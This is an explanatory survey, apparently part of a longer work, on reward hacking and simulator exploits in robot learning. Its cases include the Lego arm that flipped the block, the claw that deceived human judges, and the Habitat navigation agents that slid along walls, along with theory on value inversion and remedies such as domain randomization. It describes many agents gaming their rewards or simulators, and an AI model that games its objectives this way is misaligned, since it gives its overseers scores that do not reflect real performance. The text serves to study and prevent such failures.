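Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. This is a **wrong reward**. The same flip would have earned the same reward in a perfect simulator, or with a real arm under the same scoring rule.

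*The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a robot platform for reinforcement learning research, describes a case of a **wrong world**. In early attempts to transfer policies from simulation, a behaviour that earned high reward in the simulator could not work on the physical robot. The paper attributes such failures to imperfect models of motion or contact. Training directly on the hardware avoids them because the policy then learns from real physics. It would not have helped with the Lego block, however, and the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned.

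One way to tell the faults apart is to run the policy in the target world and keep the training reward. If the reward stays high but the outcome is bad, the reward is wrong. If the reward itself collapses, the simulated world is wrong, at least for that policy. Different tests therefore catch different faults:

| Test | Wrong reward | Wrong world |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds in the training simulator, scored by the training reward | Misses it | Misses it |
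| Training simulator, scored by a separate measure of the intended outcome | Can catch it | Usually misses it |
| Real robot, scored by the training reward | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Real robot, scored by a separate measure of the intended outcome | Can catch it | Can catch it |

For the Lego arm, a separate measure could simply check whether the red block is on the blue one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a suite of small test environments. Each has a performance function that the agent never sees. In some environments this function differs from the reward, and these test how an agent behaves when its reward is wrong.

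The training simulator can reveal a fault in its own physics when engineers already know what the fault looks like. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with about half a millimetre to spare. In fast simulators, solid parts sometimes overlap, and a policy can use the overlap to push a peg in where a real one would jam. The team wrote a routine that samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and measures how deeply any of them enters the material around the hole. During training, they discarded episodes with more than 1 millimetre of overlap and reduced the reward in the remaining episodes according to the depth of the overlap.

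They then tested the policy in 5,000 simulated trials, with overlap limits ranging from half a millimetre to none. Its success rate stayed between 84.9% and 87.6%, so its successes did not depend on deep overlap. Policies trained without both measures stayed below 40% under the strictest limit and with no limit. However, the routine checks only for overlap, so it does not detect errors in friction or in the motors.

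Measuring the outcome separately is also difficult. *CriticHack* (2026) studies learned reward models that score a robot's attempt from camera images and an instruction. Training against one such model raised a policy's success at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but also made the policy act on the wrong object more often. The same effect appeared on a physical robot, where there are no simulator errors to exploit.

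The cause is how the model scores failures. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a success, 0.6 to acting on the wrong object and 0.1 to fumbling. The ranking is sensible, but training replaces fumbles with both successes and wrong-object failures, because both score higher. An engineer who records only the success rate will see an improvement and miss the increase in wrong-object failures. *CriticHack* shows that one can predict the problem before training from the scores of the initial policy's attempts.

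Human judges can also give the wrong reward. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to look as if it was grasping the object by hovering between it and the camera. People judging from the same camera again would have approved the same behaviour. The experimenters fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

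Some cases don't fit neatly under either fault. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to learn to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents ran outside the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and won the battles. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by repairing the environment. If the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classed it as a flaw in the reward. The next section covers navigation robots that slid along simulated walls, a case that mixes both faults.

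### Value inversion

The two faults share a mathematical form. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked it out for wrong reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends it to wrong world models.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. A policy that cleans just the attic scores 1 under both the robot's reward and the owner's values. A policy that cleans just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 under the robot's reward and 2 under the owner's values. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, and Skalse and colleagues call reward functions hackable when such a pair of policies exists. If the robot's reward counts both the attic and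 the bedroom, no pair is reversed, but some policies that the owner would rank differently tie.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and changes the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A simulator and reality are two transition models for the same task. They are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

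Two policies form a value inversion when the one that scores higher in the simulator performs worse in reality. The selection inequality in the previous section concerns one pair that may form an inversion, the policy that scores best in the simulator and the policy that performs best in reality. Testing on fresh seeds can confirm the two policies' order in the simulator to any precision, but determining their order in reality requires information about reality.

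The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of possible policies is rich enough. Two models have a value inversion on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy scores the same under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies in the same order. Roughly, a policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities.

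The proof compares the gradients of the simulated and real scores. At any policy, each gradient gives the direction of change that raises that score fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises the simulated score and lowers the real one. The policy produced by this change scores higher in simulation, but lower in reality, than the policy produced by the opposite change.

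The remaining possibility is that the two directions coincide throughout the open subset. In a task with finitely many states and actions, each score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The models would then be equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

The result also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, which is a special case of the newer one.

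The theorem guarantees less than its title suggests, because the two policies in its proof differ by a tiny step and their scores may differ just as little. The proof also gives no reason to think that training will reach either policy. The theorem is compatible with Anand and colleagues' condition, under which an inaccurate simulator still has the right best policy, because the inversions can occur among the other policies. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments with deliberately flawed rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

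Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable reward exists for any finite set of policies, and the 2026 paper adds a minor condition that their proof needed. No matching guarantee holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order. Because no two models disagree, the task has no imperfect but safe model with a different ranking. It has no exploitable model either, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that exploitation persists even in finite policy sets.

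### Turning exploitation into reward hacking

For any value inversion, the 2026 paper constructs a bad reward that produces the same mistake in the correct world. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for reaching its charger by either a carpeted or a tiled route. In reality, the carpeted route succeeds 60% of the time and the tiled route 80%. In the simulator, the rates are 90% for carpet and 70% for tile, so the worse route has the higher expected reward.

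The construction starts by counting, under the real physics, how often each policy makes each choice and reaches each place. The new reward for a choice or place is the carpet policy's count minus the tile policy's count:

- choosing carpet: 1 − 0 = +1
- choosing tile: 0 − 1 = −1
- reaching the charger: 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2
- getting stuck: 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2

In the real world, the carpet policy scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.96 under the new reward, and the tile policy scores −1 − 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = −1.12. The gap of 2.08 is the sum of the squared differences in the counts, 1² + 1² + 0.2² + 0.2². This sum is positive whenever the counts differ, so the policy that scored higher in the faulty simulator always scores higher under the new reward. The other policy scores higher under the original reward, so the two rewards are hackable.

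This establishes a logical link but has little practical use. The new reward reproduces the simulator's mistake for one pair of policies and may differ from the simulator on every other pair. Computing it requires the real counts, which an engineer with only a simulator doesn't know. It also penalizes the robot for reaching its charger, which no designer would intend.

Every wrong simulator can be imitated by a wrong reward, but the converse fails because some rewards don't depend on the world at all. For example, one reward might give the robot a point each time it sends command A, and another a point each time it sends command B. Switching between these rewards reverses the ranking of a policy that always sends A and a policy that always sends B, so the rewards are hackable. But the scores depend only on which commands the robot sends, so no error in the simulator's physics can change the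 ranking.

### The safe horizon

Small inversions are nearly unavoidable on rich policy sets, so the next question in the paper is when large ones are impossible. Let ε be the tolerance. An inversion matters only if one policy scores higher by more than ε in the simulator and the other scores higher by more than ε in reality. Let δ be the model error, which is the largest one-step error (as defined in the previous section) over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step.

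The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and it is also the highest possible return. A known result, the simulation lemma, limits the simulator error of every policy:

|e(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

Suppose now that the simulator prefers π by more than ε and reality prefers π′ by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities gives

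e(π) − e(π′) > 2ε.

Neither error can be larger than B in size, so B must be greater than ε. If B is at most ε, no inversion of that size exists. Solving B = ε for h gives the longest safe horizon:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of one step's maximum reward, ε = 1, this reduces to

H = 1 + 1/√δ.

A model error of 0.01 therefore guarantees 11 steps. A horizon of 1,000 steps requires a model error of about one in a million. ANYmal's discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. That horizon requires a model error of about one in ten thousand.

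The requirement is so strict because a longer horizon gives the simulator more chances to be wrong, and an early mistake can lose more steps of reward. A tolerance of one step's reward also becomes stricter as the total reward grows. For 100 steps, allowing inversions of up to 5% of the maximum return raises the permitted error to about one in 1,900.

No better guarantee is possible from δ alone. The paper proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as a robot with two gaits. The robot earns 1 per step while it is upright and nothing after it falls. In the simulator, gait A never falls and gait B falls with probability δ at each step. In reality, the reverse is true. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the safe gait returns 11 and the risky one 10, a difference of exactly one step's reward. With a horizon of 100, they return 100 and about 50. The gait that does best in a simulator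 whose probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point can therefore earn about half as much as the alternative in reality.

The bound is also hard to apply to a walking robot, because the theorem assumes a finite number of states, whereas joint angles and positions vary continuously. If a physics engine predicts that a foot will land at exactly 10.00 centimetres and it lands at 10.01, the simulated and real transitions assign probability 1 to different states, and δ is already 1. The formula then guarantees only two steps at a tolerance of one, even though the error is a tenth of a millimetre. Grouping nearby positions into a single state would reduce δ but add errors of its own. δ is also a maximum over every state and action, so one badly simulated contact sets its value even if the policy never makes that contact.

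The bound is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast of actual inversions. The paper compares the two in a task with three states, a horizon of 10, and policies that differ in a single number. One inaccurate model had an error of 0.14, for which the bound allows inversions of up to 5.58, yet it ranked all of these policies correctly. The largest inversion was 4.35 for another model with an error of 0.64, but only 0.66 for a third with an error of 0.81.

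## Navigation robots that learned to slide along walls

Worst-case bounds give little idea of how much an exploit reduces performance on an actual robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured this for one exploit in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They ran nine navigation policies, or agents, in a real room and in a simulated copy of it, and found that agents could take shortcuts in simulation by sliding along walls, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

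### Nine agents in a real room and its copy

The agents had to reach a point in an unfamiliar building, given only its direction and distance. At each step an agent could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, and failed after 200 steps or more than 40 collisions.

All nine agents trained in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. Each trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned homes. Three agents received colour images, three received depth measurements, and three received depth that another network had estimated from colour images. Within each group, one agent trained with sliding allowed and exact movements. The other two trained with sliding disabled and random errors in their movements, at half or full strength.

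For the test, the team put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room that no agent had seen. They used three layouts of increasing difficulty and scanned each one into the Habitat simulator. Each agent attempted five routes per layout, three times each, which makes 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the simulated copy, or 810 runs for all nine agents. The real runs used a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

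The copy had the same obstacles, starting points and goals as the room, so any difference in score had to come from something other than the layout, such as the images, the robot's movements or the handling of collisions.

The study used two scores. One was the success rate. The other was success weighted by path length (SPL), which also rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ).

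Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 5 metres and the agent reaches the goal by a 6.25-metre path, it scores 0.8 for that episode.

To measure how well the simulator predicted the robot's results, Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-vs-real correlation. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated scores xᵢ and their real scores yᵢ:

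ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the agents. A value near 1 means that agents with higher simulated scores also have higher real scores, in a nearly straight-line relationship. A value near 0 means that the simulated scores are little help in choosing between agents. The measure is still in use, and Aljalbout and colleagues include it in their survey. It ignores any error that all the agents share. A simulator that added exactly 20 points to every agent's score would have a perfect correlation of 1.

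### How sliding raised the score

Habitat keeps a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits. When a forward step would end outside that area, Habitat moves the body to a nearby point on the edge, without computing contact forces for these agents. An agent that drives into a wall at 45 degrees therefore still moves about 18 centimetres along the wall with each 25-centimetre step. LoCoBot's bump sensors would have stopped it. This is a structural error in the sense used earlier, because Habitat has no friction coefficient here that an engineer could correct.

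The sliding rule comes from video games, where it makes characters easier for people to steer. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which sets out rules for testing agents that search for objects, lists four other simulators in which sliding was on by default.

The second fault was in the path measurement. Habitat recorded the length of each step as the straight-line distance between the agent's positions before and after it. This was correct along a flat wall. But if the agent slid 10 centimetres along one side of a box and 10 along the next, Habitat recorded 14 centimetres instead of 20, because the straight line cut through the corner of the box.

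Kadian and colleagues describe the resulting paths as "better than optimal". SPL gives no bonus for beating the shortest path, because it divides by the agent's path length or the shortest path length, whichever is greater. But the faulty measurement can make a detour look shorter than it was. If the shortest path is 5 metres and an agent travels 6 metres but is recorded as travelling 5.2, it scores 0.96 instead of 0.83.

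This is specification gaming with both of its usual causes, an inaccurate simulator and a faulty score. The simulator's inaccuracy mattered more. Measuring the path correctly would have lowered the SPL of some episodes, but the agent would still have reached its goal by sliding. Success rate, which does not depend on path length, was a worse predictor of real-world performance than SPL. Turning sliding off fixes both faults, because the path was mismeasured only when the agent slid.

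### Results agent by agent

With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, while their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, partly because a test can't rank agents when almost all of them score close to 100%. SPL separated the agents more and had a correlation of 0.603. Even so, 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality, which makes them value inversions.

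With sliding off, the success correlation rose to 0.844 and the SPL correlation to 0.875, and the reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The SPL scores of the individual agents in the test room were:

| Agent's input | Training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
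| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour images | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Colour images | No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour images | No sliding, full noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

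For the three agents that trained with sliding, the "sliding on" column gives results under their training rules in a new room. These SPL scores were 0.06, 0.22 and 0.19 higher than the agents' real-world SPL.

The estimated-depth agent is the clearest case of dependence on sliding. It scored 0.80 in simulation with sliding and 0.44 without. Its real score was 0.58, so its score in the repaired simulator was 0.14 too low. The repaired scores of the other two agents with estimated depth were also too low, by 0.16 and 0.08. For the remaining six agents, the repaired score was within 0.04 of the real one. This pattern suggests that most of the remaining error came from the images and not from collisions. The depth network may have been less accurate on scanned images than on images from a real camera, though the study did not test this.

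In Kadian and colleagues' tests, the three agents that trained with sliding scored 0.64, 0.58 and 0.61 on the robot, within the other six agents' range of 0.33 to 0.74. Among the agents that saw colour images, the one that trained with sliding was the best by a wide margin. The researchers write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". That may describe a single manoeuvre, in which the robot hits a wall and stops, but it does not describe the agents' overall results.

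The table can't show what sliding alone did to training, because all the agents trained with sliding were trained without movement noise, and all the others were trained with noise. Small differences between real SPL scores also mean little, because with 45 episodes per agent, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.07, or larger if repeated attempts at the same route tend to end the same way.

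The test room may also have been too easy to show how much performance sliding-trained agents lose when they can't slide. In a larger test in furnished homes, run only in simulation, turning sliding off cut these agents' SPL from around 0.6 to between 0.32 and 0.36, the lowest scores of any agents tested.

An agent did not have to learn the exploit to benefit from it. The largest overestimate in the table, 0.25, was for a colour-image agent trained with sliding off. When it bumped into something during the test with sliding on, Habitat moved it along anyway. The average overestimate was still larger for agents trained with sliding on (0.16) than for the others (0.08). One would expect this difference if training had also selected for sliding, but nine agents are too few to establish that it did.

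### Tuning a simulator on the agents it will judge

Kadian and colleagues searched over 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of movement noise, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. They then reported the improvement for the same nine agents they had used to choose the settings.

The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing a simulator, as it does to choosing a policy. With so few agents, luck can account for a good part of the highest of 22 correlations. Under the usual assumptions, a correlation of 0.844 among nine independent agents has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97.

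The result is more credible than the procedure suggests, because the team had found the sliding problem before the search and had a physical reason to remove it. The winning combination also had no movement noise, as in the original settings, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. The settings without noise did best even though a real robot's movements are never exact, and Kadian and colleagues conclude that their noise model may not have matched the robot's.

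It is better to choose the settings with some agents and check them with others. The published scores allow a rough version of this. For the six agents that used measured or estimated depth, the SPL correlation is about 0.72 with sliding on and 0.90 with it off, so using only those six would have led to the same choice. The three colour-image agents can serve as the check. Their scores in the repaired simulator are within 0.03 of their real-world scores, whereas their scores with sliding on are 0.17 to 0.25 too high.

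That check supports using the repaired simulator to evaluate agents like these nine, but it doesn't show how well the simulator would evaluate a new agent trained in it. None of the nine had trained with the repaired settings, so none had been selected for high scores under them. Once an agent is trained with those settings, the selection inequality applies to whatever errors remain in the simulator. The agent can no longer gain by sliding, but it can still gain from, say, a regularity in the scanned images that a real camera doesn't produce. The correlation depends on the set of policies tested as well as on the simulator, and optimizing in the simulator changes that set.

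Other researchers soon adopted the settings. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off and kept the limits on steps and collisions, citing how well results under these settings predicted real-world performance. The organizers of Habitat's annual competition also disabled sliding, according to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020). The best entry that year reached only 28% of its goals, but this figure does not isolate the effect of disabling sliding, because the organizers had also removed the agents' perfect location sensor and added noise.

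### New agents trained in Habitat

Later experiments give some idea of what happens to newly optimized agents, and the results are mixed.

The most favourable results come from *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022), a study by some of the same researchers. They trained agents in a version of Habitat that moves the robot directly to its next position, or leaves it in place if it would hit something. On Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, these agents succeeded in all 15 real-world episodes. Agents trained with a full physics simulation of the legs succeeded in 40% to 67%. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to overfitting to the simulated physics and partly to speed, since the simpler simulator gave its agents about ten times as much experience.

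So an agent trained without sliding can do very well on a robot. The evidence is limited because 15 successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 82%, and Spot's own collision avoidance stayed on throughout.

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, found the opposite pattern for agents that search a home for an object such as a couch. They scanned a real home and compared four versions of an agent that maps camera input directly to movements. The four versions succeeded in 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of episodes in the simulated copy, and in 0%, 0%, 10% and 30%, respectively, in the real home. By Kadian and colleagues' definition, the correlation between simulated and real performance is about −0.91.

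The last two versions differed only in their training. One learned by imitation alone, while the other also had reinforcement learning in the simulator, which raised its simulated success from 50% to 60% but lowered its real success from 30% to 10%. Each agent had only ten real episodes, so the drop from three successes to one is only suggestive. There is stronger evidence for the overall gap between simulation and reality. Over 60 episodes in six homes, the best of the four versions succeeded 23% of the time, while agents of this type had succeeded 77% of the time on a similar benchmark in simulation.

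Gervet and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and real performance to the images rather than to collisions. A network that learned to label objects in simulated images did much worse on real ones. A second type of agent, which converts what it sees into a simple map and plans on that, had a success rate of 81% in simulation and 90% in real homes. But its failures had almost entirely different causes in the two settings, largely flaws in the scans in simulation and mostly depth sensor errors in real homes. A simulator can therefore predict an agent's success rate fairly well and still mislead an engineer about what to fix.

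*EmbodiedSplat* (Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing the question that the original study left open, because it trained agents in a scan of the room where the robot would be tested. The researchers scanned a university lounge with a phone, built two 3D models of it by different methods, and trained an agent from scratch in each. Tested in its own model with new starting points and goals, which amounts to a fresh-seed test, each agent was nearly perfect. On the robot, one reached 5 of 10 goals and the other 1 of 10.

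Part of that drop may come from the step limit, which was 100 per episode for the robot and 1,000 in simulation. But both agents had the same limits and nearly the same simulated scores, so those scores couldn't be used to predict which would do better on the robot. Chhablani and colleagues think the better agent benefited from a model that preserved more visual detail.

The same study reports sim-vs-real correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for its two models, as high as those of the repaired Habitat. The correlation can therefore be high even when simulation greatly overestimates the performance of agents that train only in the scan. Agents that had first trained in hundreds of other scanned homes did better. Further training in the lounge models raised the number of real goals they reached from 5 to 7 out of 10.

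### Sliding after 2020

Habitat still allows sliding unless the user turns it off. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the code of six navigation projects and found that five had turned sliding off. The sixth kept the default and reported a 92% success rate at finding the place shown in a photograph, close to the best published result.

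To find out how much of that success depended on sliding, Monaci and colleagues trained agents of the same design with sliding on and with it off. The agent trained with sliding succeeded 83.6% of the time when tested with sliding. When sliding was turned off only for the test, its success rate fell to 54.6%, partly because it often got stuck against obstacles. The agent trained without sliding did even worse, at 31.7%.

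To explain this result, Monaci and colleagues propose that sliding lets an untrained agent practise, because without it the agent gets stuck so often that it rarely sees the goal and never learns to recognize it. In support of this, a larger agent whose vision network had already learned to compare images showed the reverse pattern. When tested with sliding off, it scored 81.7% after training without sliding and 59.5% after training with it. The same effect might explain why the best colour-image agent on Kadian and colleagues' robot had trained with sliding.

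An exploit in the training simulator can therefore inflate an agent's score and also help it learn skills that still work without the exploit. Monaci and colleagues trained the smaller agent first with sliding and then without it, which raised its success rate without sliding to 65.7%.

Sliding is still common in a related field, where agents follow everyday spoken-style directions such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table". In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents on 1,839 routes. Turning sliding off lowered the agents' success rates by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav fell from 67.5% to 31.4%, and from first place to third. Of the surveyed papers that report standard results for this task, only three state whether sliding was on.

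These tests used no physical robot, and a physical robot that brushes a wall might do better than a simulated one that Habitat holds in place. But the tests show that an engineer who suspects sliding can look for it in the simulator, because Habitat can flag every step that an obstacle cuts short. With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes, depending on the agent, contained at least one such step. With sliding off, 44% to 91% of those successes became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact. The failures in the latter group presumably reflect random variation between runs, because the collision rule applies only on contact.

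The check has to use that flag. Some programs instead count a collision only when the agent fails to move. Pham and colleagues found that this method misses 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact, because a sliding agent keeps moving.

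## Noise, randomized physics and weaker optimizers as remedies

Turning off sliding in Habitat removed a fault that researchers had already found. Engineers seldom have a complete list of their simulator's faults, so many rely on domain randomization, which doesn't require one. It draws new values for friction, mass and other settings in each episode. It also supports a serious objection to the argument that testing a policy in its training simulator cannot expose simulator exploits.

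If the floor's friction coefficient is 0.4 in one episode and 0.9 in the next, a trick that works only at 0.4 earns little reward on average. A policy that scores well across thousands of different simulators must depend on features they share. If those features are all also true of the real world, the policy has no shared error to exploit, and a test in the randomized simulator measures real skill.

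This reply has an exact form. Let ξ be one complete setting of the simulator's parameters, and J(π, ξ) the policy's expected score under it. Suppose that some setting ξ* reproduces reality, that ξ* lies in the randomized range, and that the policy scores at least s at every setting in the range. Then

J_real(π) = J(π, ξ*) ≥ s.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't require knowing which setting matches reality. An average score gives a weaker guarantee, because a policy that averages 95% may fail completely at 5% of the settings, and reality may match one of those. The main question is whether any setting in the range reproduces reality closely enough for the policy being tested.

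### Too little and too much noise

Roboticists studied a version of this remedy long before it had its present name. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, asked how much noise a simulator should contain. They fitted equations to measurements of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and used the equations to build a simulator. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to design small neural networks that controlled the robot. Some networks had to steer it quickly around an arena without hitting anything, and others had to steer it to a lamp.

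For each task the researchers ran evolution five times without noise on the sensors and motors, five times with about as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They gave each of the 30 resulting controllers two marks out of ten, one for its behaviour in repeated simulated tests and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The average marks were:

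| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: simulated behaviour | Avoiding obstacles: match with reality | Seeking light: simulated behaviour | Seeking light: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and each average covers only five controllers. Still, realistic noise gave the best match in both tasks, by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

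One obstacle avoider from the noiseless simulator shows why the amount of noise matters. In simulation it always turned through exactly 90 degrees, which kept it circling the arena indefinitely. Its network was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it left its circuit and hit things.

The other was a light seeker from the simulator with double noise. It had a sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, the light on both sensors was slightly too weak to register. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. On the real robot, which had half as much noise, the same network jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour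 in simulation and 2 for its match with reality, the lowest match score of all 30.

This controller exploited the extra noise that the researchers had hoped would obscure the simulator's faults. More tests in the same simulator would not have exposed the problem, because they would have included the same noise.

### Jakobi's conditions for transfer

Two years later, Jakobi (1997) explained the failure in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. The double noise was present in every trial, so controllers could rely on it. To prevent this, a simulator should add noise within each trial and also vary its settings, including its noise levels, between trials. Each controller's score should then be its average over several trials.

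Jakobi proposed two conditions that together are enough for a controller to transfer. The controller must rely only on simulator features that have a counterpart in reality, and it must tolerate errors in how the simulator models those features. To meet the first condition, the designer varies every feature without a real counterpart so widely that the only dependable strategy is to ignore it. To meet the second, the designer varies the remaining features slightly, by about as much as the simulator is likely to get them wrong.

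Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator modelled only an endless straight corridor, with no junction. At the end of the robot's run, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor at right angles to the first. This put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall very high in some trials, low in others and random in others. The corridor widths, starting angles, wheel speeds and sensor ranges also varied from trial to trial.

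The evolutionary run simulated the equivalent of 17 months of driving in about four hours. Jakobi then tested one evolved network 60 times on the real robot, in corridors of three widths, and it succeeded every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation, where widths were between 13 and 23 centimetres.

A second experiment also supports the reply. A robot with a camera had to drive towards a white triangle and away from a white square. Other researchers had evolved controllers for this task directly on the real robot. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in certain lighting but failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator reproduced the effect of the lamps very crudely. A camera pixel aimed at a wall could take any value from 0 to 13, a pixel aimed at a shape took 14 or 15, and a pixel aimed at the floor or ceiling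 could take any value at all. Controllers from this simulator were extremely robust on the real robot. The comparison is uneven because the earlier controllers evolved without the lamps, but it still shows that controllers trained on real hardware under fixed conditions can also come to depend on those conditions.

Both successes depended on facts about the real world. Jakobi could set the limit of 13 for wall pixels because it almost always held in the real arena. He could randomize the false wall because he had put it there himself. He writes that the hardest part of the method is identifying the false features, because most of them arise by accident and can be "quite subtle and hard to spot". An engineer who doesn't know that a physics engine computes friction wrongly has no reason to randomize that part of the code.

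### Measuring where the simulator fails

Another remedy is to find out by experiment which behaviours a simulator gets wrong. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that their team had transfer problems with all three physics engines it tried. The team's most promising alternative was the transferability approach, which Mouret developed with Sylvain Koos and Stéphane Doncieux. It starts from the observation that simulated score and transfer conflict, because the behaviours with the highest simulated scores often rely on badly modelled physics.

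The method runs a few simulated behaviours on the real robot and records how much the real and simulated results differ. A learning algorithm then predicts that difference for other behaviours from features of their simulated motion. Evolution selects for behaviours that combine a high simulated score with a small predicted difference. Ten or twenty real trials can be enough, because learning to avoid a type of behaviour is easier than correcting the simulated physics behind it.

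On a four-legged robot, the simulated and real scores of the best gait from ordinary simulated evolution differed by more than 100%. For high-scoring gaits from the transferability approach, they differed by less than 10%. The physics engine was therefore accurate enough for some good gaits, but selecting by simulated score alone had led evolution away from them.

The method uses the real trials to estimate the simulator error, e(π) in the earlier notation, and avoids policies for which it is large. A later experiment by the same team divided the work between simulation and real trials in a similar way. The researchers used a simulator of an intact six-legged robot to produce thousands of different gaits, then damaged the real robot and found a gait that worked in about a dozen real trials.

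Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also suggest that simulators should report how much confidence a predicted score deserves. One way would be to rerun each behaviour with different friction values and see how much the score varies. This would flag a gait that depends on one particular value. It would not help with effects the engine omits, and they give air resistance and other aerodynamics as an example. If no rerun models air resistance, the scores can agree closely and all be wrong.

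### Weaker optimizers

If selection brings out a simulator's errors, less selection should bring out fewer of them. Researchers in Brussels came to this idea through work on robot swarms, groups of simple robots that work together and run identical software. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared the most popular and advanced methods for evolving neural networks to control such swarms in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. The networks did well in simulation and poorly on real robots. The ranking of the methods in simulation also disappeared in reality, so an engineer would have gained nothing by choosing a method on its simulated results.

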